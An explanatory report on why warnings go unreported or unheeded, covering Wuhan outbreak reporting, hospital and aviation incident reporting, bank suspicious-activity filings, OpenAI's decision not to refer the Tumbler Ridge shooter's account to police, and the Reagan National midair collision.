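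Swaine found no clear evidence that officials deliberately hid an outbreak they knew was deadly and highly contagious. He thinks rigid criteria, level-by-level approval and fear of causing panic might explain most of their behaviour. Like Lv and colleagues, he relied largely on press reports and official statements, and no authoritative investigation had taken place when Shen wrote in 2020.

### What China changed in 2025

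Legislators rewrote the rules only after China had abandoned its zero-COVID policy. A revised infectious disease law, approved in April 2025, took effect that September, and a new law on public health emergencies took effect in November. The main changes for people who report are immunity from liability, which legislators highlighted when debating the emergency law, and a ban in both laws on concealing, delaying or interfering with reports. The revised infectious disease law now lets officials impose the strictest controls on an outbreak before anyone has identified its cause.

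Other measures reduce the dependence on hospital managers, so a city that wanted to hide an outbreak would have to suppress more than one source of information. A November 2025 notice instructed provinces to build or improve hotlines, websites and other channels for the public to report signs of an outbreak. In February 2026 the national disease control administration announced rewards for the first people or institutions to report a major one. New surveillance rules require hospitals to track visits to fever clinics and report anything abnormal, and they add other sources such as online drug sales.

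Yang expects these reforms to improve the next response but doubts that they remove the original problem. Local governments keep much of their authority over health officials, and reporting bad news in the first uncertain days of an outbreak can still be dangerous. The law can protect a doctor from prosecution or a fine more easily than from being passed over for promotion by her boss. Yang was writing in April 2026, before any outbreak comparable to Wuhan's had tested the new rules.

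### The reporter's choice

Whether immunity makes a difference depends on what a report costs the person who makes it. A simple inequality describes the choice for a doctor, a pilot or an engineer at an AI company. People stay silent when

expected cost of reporting > chance of being found out × penalty for staying silent

The expected harm from making a report is the severity of a possible consequence, such as a reprimand, multiplied by its likelihood. The time spent on the form is also a drawback, but the examples below do not include it.

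Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose. She thinks a report would lead to a reprimand in 30% of cases, and she would give up 20 days' pay to avoid one, so reporting costs her the equivalent of 6 days' pay on average. If she says nothing, the hospital has a 10% chance of finding out, and she would then lose 40 days' pay for concealing the error. Silence costs her only 4 days' pay on average, so she stays silent. The table shows how her choice changes with the rules. All the numbers are invented.

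| Situation | Expected cost of reporting (days' pay) | Expected cost of silence (days' pay) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity | 30% × 20 = 6 | 10% × 40 = 4 | Silence |
| Immunity cuts the chance of a reprimand to 5% | 5% × 20 = 1 | 10% × 40 = 4 | Report |
| No immunity, but double the penalty for silence | 30% × 20 = 6 | 10% × 80 = 8 | Report |
| Immunity, but only a 1% chance of being found out | 5% × 20 = 1 | 1% × 40 = 0.4 | Silence |

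Immunity and harsher penalties both persuade her here, but penalties become expensive when a hospital also punishes the original mistake. Suppose it punishes every dosing error it learns about, and adds a further penalty if the nurse concealed it. Reporting then brings the punishment for the error with certainty, while silence brings both punishments one time in ten. If *E* is the punishment for the error, *F* the penalty for concealment and *p* the chance of being found out, she reports only if

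*E* < *p* × (*E* + *F*), which means *F* > *E* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If concealment has a 10% chance of being found out, the extra penalty for it has to be more than nine times the punishment for the error for reporting to be the better choice. A hospital that doubles its punishment for errors must also double its penalty for concealment to preserve the incentive to report. If people who report are immune from punishment for the error, even a small penalty for concealment is enough.

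The last row of the table shows that immunity fails when nobody else noticed the mistake. The nurse then risks almost nothing by staying silent, so even a slight risk from reporting is greater. But the inequality leaves out that many people want the problem fixed. If the nurse would give up 10 days' pay to see the dosing fault corrected, and thinks a report has a 20% chance of achieving that, reporting is worth 2 days' pay to her and she reports. This motive weakens when staff expect nothing to come of a report, which was the most common of the three complaints among the healthcare workers described earlier.

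In Wuhan, a hospital head risked far more by reporting than by staying silent. If he defied the city's health commission, he could expect it to notice and end his career. No rule set a penalty for leaving the online system unused, so he ran almost no risk by not reporting, however likely Beijing was to find out. The authorities also made an example of people who spoke. Police made Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues online, sign a statement that his warning was an illegal rumour, and other doctors could see what might happen to them if they gave a warning.

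The inequality also connects the two explanations of the Wuhan case. An official who expects an outbreak to fade out also expects that nobody will ask about it, so underestimating the danger makes him think he is less likely to be found out. The central government later dismissed two health officials and the Communist Party secretaries of the city and the province. These severe punishments could have changed the decisions of December 2019 only if officials had expected them.

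### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Testing the inequality requires a count of unreported events from a source other than the reports themselves. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, produced such a count for hospitals. It drew a random sample of 780 patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm from medical care, and physicians then reviewed the suspicious cases and identified 302 harmful events. The office asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event, and received answers about 293.

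HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported 40 of 293 patient harm events (14%), although all 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. Staff had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, those that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported deaths included four from bleeding after patients received blood thinners. The true share reported could be somewhat higher, because some reports may have been lost in the two years before the inspectors asked, and some hospitals may have withheld reports for fear of lawsuits.

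The inspectors also asked administrators why staff had not reported events. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought staff had not seen anything reportable, for example because they had noticed no clear error or had regarded the harm as an expected side effect. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported. For these, the administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported all the events in this second group, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%.

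These answers are evidence against the inequality as a general explanation of why staff stay silent. Most unreported incidents seem to have gone unreported because staff did not think they had anything to report, and immunity would not have changed their minds. Fear of blame is not among the listed reasons. However, the administrators were guessing at their staff's reasons, and were describing their own hospitals to federal inspectors. Staff who had kept quiet out of fear would have had little reason to tell the administrators.

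The figures for serious harm also fit the inequality poorly. A death is more likely to attract questions than a rash, so staff should report deaths more often, but they reported 11% of the most serious events and 14% of events overall. Perhaps the blame they expect grows with the harm and cancels the greater risk of discovery. But if the theory can explain either result this way, these figures do little to test it.

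Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events linked to catheters, such as infections. A fall is sudden and hard to hide, while an infection develops over days and may have several causes, so the chance of being found out could explain the difference. Training could explain it equally well, because hospitals had put much of their safety effort into falls.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, examined harm among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. Their systems had missed 49% of these, and the inspectors could not determine whether hospitals had captured another 16%. That leaves about 35% that hospitals had definitely captured, compared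 with 14% a decade earlier. Part of the rise may come from wider counting, because the later study included events in other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

Even when staff report an event, the hospital may not pass it on to state or federal authorities as required. HHS OIG's companion study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but reported only five. The sample is tiny, but the hospitals had already recorded these events, so a failure to notice them cannot explain why the other ten went unreported. The hospitals may have misunderstood the rules or been reluctant to invite an inspection.

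Nursing homes are a larger example of the same kind. They failed to report 43% of the falls in which Medicare residents suffered major injuries and went to hospital, according to *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's page listing its studies. Falls this serious are hard to overlook, and hospital staff had reported all the falls in the 2008 sample to their own employers. The obstacle in nursing homes may therefore have arisen after staff noticed the falls, although the two studies cover different institutions and different kinds of report.

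### Immunity for pilots

In American aviation, making a safety report protects the person who makes it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975, and NASA runs it for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report errors and hazards, including their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report.

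Pilots who report a violation to NASA within ten days get limited immunity. If the FAA discovers the violation by other means, it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot had no violation established in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule.

This changes both sides of the inequality. Suppose a pilot drifts from an assigned altitude and thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will pursue it and suspend his licence for 30 days. If he stays silent, he loses an average of 1.5 days of flying. A report takes perhaps half an hour, brings almost no risk because NASA has no power over his licence, and cancels the suspension if the FAA pursues him. He gains by reporting even if he cares nothing about safety. In the nurse's case, immunity only made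 a report less dangerous, whereas the pilot's report also protects him from suspension. He therefore has a reason to report even when he is unlikely to be found out, which is when ordinary immunity fails.

Airlines have a similar scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. Since 1997 it has let employees of airlines and repair stations report problems to a partnership that includes the employer, the FAA and usually a union. Employees may report events that involve an alleged breach of the regulations, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program*. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes the aim as solving safety problems through corrective action, without punishment or discipline. But a lawyer warns in Corporate Compliance Insights that a report does not protect the employee in every case.

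The contrast with hospitals fits the inequality, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Inspectors searched patient records to work out what share of harm hospital staff report. Without a similar count of cockpit errors, nobody can say what share pilots report, and a large number of reports could still cover only a small fraction of the errors. Flight data recorders could provide that count for some errors, such as flying too fast on approach.

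Aviation differs from medicine in more than immunity. A pilot who leaves the assigned altitude has broken a specific rule at an identifiable moment, whereas hospital staff often cannot tell whether an infection was anybody's mistake. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, so they have a personal interest in seeing faults corrected. This fits the earlier suggestion by Bommasani and colleagues that reporting works best for risks the reporters want fixed.

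Confidentiality encourages people to report some kinds of error more than others. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe, found that how often pilots reported incidents depended on the type of failure behind them, such as a slip in handling the aircraft, a poor decision or a broken rule. Opportunities to learn were scarcest for incidents that began with a poor decision. Confidential reporting helped airlines learn, but a pilot may find a bad decision more embarrassing to describe than a slip, and immunity can do little about that embarrassment.

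### Whether more reports mean fewer accidents

Even a scheme that succeeds in collecting reports may not make anyone safer. The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so it can rise because there are more events or because people report more of them. Suppose a hospital has 100 harmful events a year and staff report 14% of them. If the share rises to 38%, the hospital receives 38 reports instead of 14, although patients are no safer. If the number of events also halves, it receives 19, which still looks worse than 14. HHS OIG inspectors interviewed 34 administrators for the 2012 study, and ten mentioned that their data were difficult to interpret. The example given was a rise in reports.

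A fall in accidents after an airline introduces immunity is not enough to show that the reports caused it, because airlines keep improving their aircraft, training and navigation equipment, and those that welcome reports are probably more careful in other ways. A fair test would compare similar airlines that adopted immunity at different times and measure accidents or recorded errors separately from the reports. Fatal accidents are so rare that the comparison would need many airlines or many years.

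A warning also has to change what somebody does. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) used cockpit voice recordings to study how crews raised concerns in real emergencies. It concluded that speaking up to a superior is not enough, and that it also matters whether the superior listens.

Immunity could do harm if people took less care, knowing a report would protect them. The NASA scheme limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and pilots with a recent violation on record, but this also leaves out some of the people with the most to hide. Immunity for honest mistakes does not help a pilot who broke a rule on purpose or a hospital manager who ordered staff not to report, so the chance of being found out still matters most for them.

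It is also uncertain how far aviation's success carries over to urgent warnings. A ten-day window suits a scheme that collects reports for later study, but an outbreak that doubles every five days grows fourfold in that time. An alarm system would have to protect people who call within hours and give their names before they know whether they are right, including those who turn out to be wrong. A doctor who fears punishment for a false alarm has a reason to wait for more cases. Neither the hospital studies nor the European pilot study measured how long people hesitated before they reported.

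## How serious a warning must be before it is passed on

Someone who is willing to report a problem still has to decide whether it is serious enough. Many reporting rules set this threshold with an adjective. American banks must report "suspicious" payments, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells police about threats it considers "imminent and credible". Each adjective stands for some probability that the warning is real, and comparing the consequences of reporting and not reporting gives a rough idea of how high that probability should be.

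### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Take the regional health officer who received the village nurse's call. Let *p* be the probability, in his judgement, that the well is contaminated. If he passes the warning on and it is false, the ministry wastes a trip and the village loses its well for a few days. Call that cost *A*. If he keeps it to himself and it is true, people go on drinking the water, at a cost of *M*. Passing the warning on therefore costs (1 − *p*) × *A* on average, and holding it back costs *p* × *M*. He should pass it on when

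(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *M*, which means *p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm does as much harm as losing five days' work, and a missed incident does as much harm as losing 95. The threshold for passing on a warning is then 5 ÷ (5 + 95), or 5%, so an officer who receives a warning from a nurse should ring the ministry even if he thinks the nurse is probably wrong. Few people would call a 5% suspicion credible, so an officer told to pass on only credible warnings would stay silent in cases where he should call under this rule.

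*M* should include only the harm that a report could prevent. If the ministry never acts on such calls, holding one back does no harm, and no probability is high enough to justify the effort of calling. How bad a false alarm or a missed warning seems also depends on who is judging. The officer may care mostly about looking foolish, while the villagers care mostly about their children, so they can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to call.

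The rule leaves out a third choice, which is to check the warning first. A check makes sense if it is quick and likely to change the decision, but an outbreak may grow during it.

### Why rare dangers produce so many false alarms

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is real, and a check catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million cases, it catches 90 of the 100 real ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 111 for each real case it catches. A flagged case therefore has only about a 0.9% chance of being real, although the check is right about 99% of the time.

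By the threshold rule, passing on every flagged case is still worthwhile if a miss is more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of a deadly outbreak but is much less likely for a faulty form.

Catching more of the real cases barely improves the ratio of false alarms to real cases. A check that caught all 100 would still raise 100 false alarms for each one. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that number to 11. Organisations therefore usually add a second check, often a human reviewer after an automatic filter. If the second check were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, 81 real cases and about 100 false ones would pass both, a ratio close to one to one. However, the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 real cases instead of ten. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the alarming words that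 trigger the filter may well mislead the reviewer too.

These percentages are also hard to know in advance. If the check wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless cases instead of 1%, there are 167 false alarms for each real case instead of 111. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a similar difficulty in estimating how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, because small differences in method can considerably change estimates of such rare events. The 90% is even harder to measure, because an organisation that sees one real case every few years has almost nothing to test its check on.

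### What overload does to a central office

False alarms also delay the real warnings behind them. The simplest model of a queue has one office that takes reports in order, with reports arriving at random moments and some taking longer to handle than others. The average time from a report's arrival to the end of its handling is

time in days = 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

An office that can handle 50 reports a day needs about half an hour for each. The table shows how long a report spends there, counting a day as 24 hours.

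| Reports arriving per day | Average time to handle a report, including the wait |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1 hour |
| 40 | 2.4 hours |
| 45 | 4.8 hours |
| 48 | 12 hours |
| 49 | 24 hours |

At 50 a day or more, the queue grows without limit. The delay rises steeply as the office nears capacity because it has too little spare time to clear the backlog from one busy morning before the next.

One extra report therefore causes much more delay than the half hour somebody spends on it. Going from 40 reports a day to 41 delays each of the others by about 16 minutes, which adds up to 11 hours of delay every day. Going from 48 to 49 delays each of the others by 12 hours, which adds up to 24 days of delay every day. Because a false alarm causes far more delay when the office is almost full, the threshold for reporting ought to rise with the load, but the person deciding whether to report usually doesn't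 know how long the queue is.

Sorting reports by urgency shortens the wait for the most urgent ones, provided that somebody can recognise them without reading them in full. The formula also assumes that staff work as quickly and carefully however many false alarms they have seen. Some evidence suggests that they don't, a problem hospitals call alarm fatigue.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) reports on 36 nurses observed for 210 hours, during which bedside monitors sounded 5,070 alarms. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no intervention or consultation, and on the ordinary ward 99% did not. The more of these unnecessary alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next alarm.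 The study was observational, and nurses may have been slower partly because they were busier or already knew the patient was stable. Even so, slower responses would also delay help in a real emergency.

### Banks that report too much

Penalties for silence made the nurse in the earlier dosing example more willing to report, but they can also make people report too much. Banking has the longest record of this. Since 1996 American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering or other crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that makes them available to police and other agencies. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to report. When Takáts (2006) analysed the system in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the fines included $50 million for AmSouth Bank, while a bank that reported an innocent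 customer paid nothing.

In Takáts's model, a bank sees either a worrying or a reassuring sign about a transaction, and neither is conclusive. The bank can only choose whether to file a report, because a short form can't convey everything it knows about the customer. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering in a transaction the bank did not report. Nobody can later reconstruct exactly what the bank knew, so the fine depends on how the case turned out rather than on the evidence the bank had at the time.

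With invented numbers, the bank's calculation looks like this. One transaction in 100 is laundering, and the sign points the right way 90% of the time. A worrying sign then means an 8.3% probability of laundering, and a reassuring one about 0.11%. Suppose filing a report costs $50 and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. The bank reports a transaction when

probability of laundering × 10% × fine > $50

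A bank reports the worrying transactions if the fine for failing to report laundering is above $6,000. If the fine is above $446,000, the bank also reports the reassuring ones, because even a tiny risk of such a fine costs more than filing the form. The government then receives a report on every transaction and learns nothing from them, because a reported transaction has the same 1% probability of being laundering as one picked at random.

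Takáts drew three conclusions from the full model, in which the government also chooses how much to investigate. Fines should be moderate, because the government needs banks' judgement as informants and the threat of a huge fine distorts it. A small fee for each report might help, because each report dilutes the value of the others. Fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government then investigates more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to keep it reporting.

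As evidence, Takáts pointed out that American fines and reports had both risen over the previous ten years while prosecutions for laundering had fallen, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Regulators had also complained of "defensive filing", reports that banks file mainly to protect themselves. The pattern fits the model, but prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, such as prosecutors turning to different crimes.

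In Italy, by contrast, inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found this using confidential data on inspections and on the quality of the reports banks filed. The finding doesn't refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that banks under too little pressure report too little. Italian banks may have been below the point where more pressure does harm. Together, the two results suggest that enforcement helps up to a level that nobody has located.

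American filings have continued to grow. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) put the previous year's average at 12,870 a day. More fraud could explain part of the rise.

Investigators appear to value the reports, judging by FinCEN's figures on how agencies use them. In the 2025 fiscal year, agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data, which also includes reports of large cash transactions. In 88.6% of the cases that the US tax service's criminal investigators opened, the main subject already appeared in at least one filing. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to the data.

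Far fewer cases began with a report. Filings of some kind started 11.7% of the tax investigators' cases. About nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports, so these reports started roughly one case in ten. About 20,000 of the year's reports, or around 0.4%, named a person under investigation in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, although other agencies use the reports too.

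So most reports seem to serve as an archive that investigators search once they have a name from another source. Excess reports do little harm in an archive, because a search engine can skip the useless ones, but they can make an urgent warning harder to find. FinCEN does not publish how many reports investigators read soon after filing, or how long a useful report waits to be read.

FinCEN also runs a much smaller channel for urgent cases. When criminals trick somebody into sending money abroad, its Rapid Response Program asks foreign authorities to freeze the funds. The programme handled 392 referrals involving $362.6 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and foreign partners froze about half the money. These warnings come from victims who know they have lost money, so there are few false alarms.

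### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

An AI company that watches for dangerous users has a similar problem, but with far more conversations to screen and far fewer real cases. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities". She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder, citing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police.

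Some of the OpenAI employees who reviewed the account recommended a referral. The Next Web (2026) reports that they saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm to others, but that the company's leaders applied a "higher threshold" and decided against one. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the police had published her name, the company discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban.

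O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had found the account, and human reviewers had then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. Based on what they could see, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. She described referrals as difficult decisions in which the company tries to protect users' privacy while acting when public safety requires it.

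The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's legal team had argued for privacy in a meeting where other staff wanted more referrals. OpenAI typically made 15 to 30 referrals a year at the time, according to *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, Inshorts' summary of the article.

A mistaken referral can do harm beyond the loss of privacy. Police may turn up at the home of a teenager who was writing a story, and people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them to anyone. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI cites as a success. The company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic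 tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the referral saved a child or put an innocent man in jail.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Users no longer have to mention a target, a means and a time before the company can treat them as an imminent risk. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

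Her letter is dated 16 days after the shooting, but it describes work with the experts that had begun several months before, so some of the loosening seems to have come before the attack. A new threshold normally applies only to new cases, so OpenAI would not reassess an account it had already reviewed and banned unless somebody went back to it. The Canadian minister said in March that the company would apply its new standards to past cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

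OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's current procedure. Automated systems flag conversations for trained staff, who read each one in context and then dismiss it, ban the user or send it on. Staff investigate a small number of cases for longer and rate the risk against structured criteria. These steps are successive filters of the kind described above, and each removes false alarms at the risk of also removing a real case.

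According to Rijo, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. If the earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year is right, the annual rate has risen at least 27-fold. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with earlier quarters or say how many referrals led to an arrest.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. People who were at the school filed another 30 suits on 2 September, and British Columbia's government sued later that month. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the main new allegation in the September suits. The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them.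 In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, or somebody under him made the decision, and that Altman approved it. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it.

OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, and he said political and public relations concerns play no part. In November Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts in the legal team make these judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

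Under the threshold rule, the dispute is partly about whose harms counted. A public relations team would probably give more weight to the embarrassment of reporting an innocent user, which would raise the threshold. Lawyers might also raise it for fear of breaching privacy. The harms the decision-maker considered matter more than who made the decision, and neither side has published the records that would show which harms those were.

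OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that American free speech law protects conversations with a chatbot. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that one plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that required psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Its privacy policy allowed but did not require it to share users' data with the authorities to protect the public (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). State laws that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to governments are separate from a duty to warn the police about a user.

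### The June 2025 decision without hindsight

A fair judgement has to leave out how the case ended and what OpenAI learned later, including anything from the second account, which did not exist when the staff met. In June 2025 the staff had several days of violent scenarios, an automatic flag and the opinions of their own reviewers. In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* published the first detailed description of what both accounts contained, including questions asked on the day of the attack about the timing of school shootings. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises that description but does not always make clear which account a passage came from.

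On this evidence, OpenAI was consistent in banning the account without calling the police. A mistaken ban inconveniences a user, who can appeal, so a low probability of an attack justifies it. A mistaken call to the police harms her much more, so it requires a higher probability. How much higher depends on how bad an attack is compared with an unnecessary police visit, and on how likely the police are to prevent the attack after a tip. OpenAI has never stated either value.

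Suppose an attack is as bad as 100,000 unnecessary police visits, and the police would prevent one attack in ten if called. Missing an attack is then as bad, on average, as 10,000 unnecessary visits, so under the rule, a call is justified if the probability of an attack is above about one in 10,000. If an attack is instead as bad as 1,000 visits, the threshold rises to about 1%.

Nobody has published the share of such users who go on to attack anyone, so the probability in this case is a guess. It was very likely at least one in 10,000, because the account had passed an automatic filter and trained reviewers wanted to call the police, but it could easily have been below 1%. If it was one in 1,000, a policy of referring every similar user would send the police to 10,000 homes for each attack prevented. Somebody who would accept 100,000 visits to prevent one attack should support that policy,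 but somebody who would accept only 1,000 should not.

The higher figure seems closer to what most people would choose when several children might die, provided that most visits end with a conversation at the door. If so, OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, and a rule that required credible planning was too strict for this kind of harm. The case for calling is weaker if many visits end like the Brazilian one, with weeks in detention. It also depends on what the police would have done. British Columbia claims that a single telephone call could have prevented the tragedy, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That is possible, but nobody knows whether the police would have found enough to act on. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that Van Rootselaar had a history of contacts with the police over her mental health.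 An officer who received the tip might have connected it with that history, which OpenAI did not have.

Requiring a threat to be imminent is harder to defend than requiring it to be credible. Waiting makes sense if a danger is months away and somebody keeps watching, because new evidence may settle the matter. But OpenAI lost its best view of the user when it banned her account without alerting the police. It could have foreseen in June that she might open another account, since it already had a system for detecting banned users who did. A company that is about to stop watching someone has reason to lower its threshold for a referral, and the ban probably should have prompted a second discussion about making one.

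### Whether AI companies will now report too much

Before the shooting, OpenAI had more to fear from reporting innocent users than from missing a dangerous one. The lawsuits have changed that, much as fines did for the banks. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from them, and he wants governments to require AI companies to report violent threats. If such a law punished only missed cases, however, Takáts's model predicts that companies would soon report every user who wrote a violent story.

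That has not happened so far. More than 200 referrals in three months is a little over two a day, across an unknown number of countries, while American banks file about 13,000 reports a day with one office. A court could also judge an AI company more fairly than a bank, because chat logs preserve what the reviewers saw. It could ask whether the decision was reasonable on that evidence, instead of punishing the company for the outcome. It would need the logs to do this, but OpenAI's lawyers are trying to keep thousands of Van Rootselaar's messages sealed.

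OpenAI has promised to publish a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Even full referral counts would not show how many real threats fall below the threshold. To find out, someone would have to follow up a sample of the users whom OpenAI flagged but did not refer, much as federal inspectors found unreported harm by reading hospital records.

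## Why reports that reach the centre may lead to no action

A warning can meet every threshold and reach the right office without leading to action. Shortages of money and staff help explain why response was the weakest step in most of the 7-1-7 data. But officials also fail to take steps that cost almost nothing, such as removing a route from a map.

Reports can lead to no action partly because the rules for deciding on them are incomplete. A complete rule states who may order an action, what evidence is enough, how long the decision may take and who decides instead if that person can't be reached. If a rule names only the person in charge, an urgent report can wait for weeks without anybody breaking the rule.

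In the village with the contaminated well, the ministry could receive the regional officer's call and still leave the well open. Reports might come in from five villages on the same water supply without anyone reading them together. The water department and the disease department might each assume that the other will order the closure. Or the one official with the authority to order it might know that doing so will bring a furious call from the governor, while nobody will blame her for another week of illness. Someone would have to read the reports together in the first case, make one department responsible for the order in the second, and make the order less risky for the official in the third. Real cases usually mix these failures, so fixing one may leave the others in place.

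### Close encounters near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. According to its report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport, but the Federal Aviation Administration had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time.

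The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet near the airport. Planes landing on runway 33 came in low across the same bank. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that investigators had found that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach. About half of the 523 helicopter flights that investigators checked on this stretch exceeded the ceiling at some point. Controllers mostly relied on helicopter pilots to spot the planes and steer clear, a method called visual separation, which sets no minimum distance.

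Several sets of records contained signs of the danger, and Homendy describes how little use anyone made of them before the collision.

| Record | What it held | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Radar tracks | Helicopters on two river routes came within 500 feet of planes 5.6 times a month on average, 2018–25 | The FAA had not used them to count close encounters |
| The FAA's automatic risk-detection system | Planes and helicopters came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically 390 times a month, 2021–24 | Reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule |
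| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | About 15 instructions a month to pilots near the airport to climb or descend, 2023–25 | Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had triggered any |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, 2020–24 | The jet's operator read its own pilots' reports but had no access to the radar data |
| Army safety reports | No reports of near collisions | The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data |

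The automatic system sent 874 preliminary reports about the area to FAA reviewers between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near collision. Visual separation helps explain this. A helicopter pilot who has said he can see the plane may pass a few hundred feet from it without breaking any rule, so a reviewer checking for violations finds nothing wrong.

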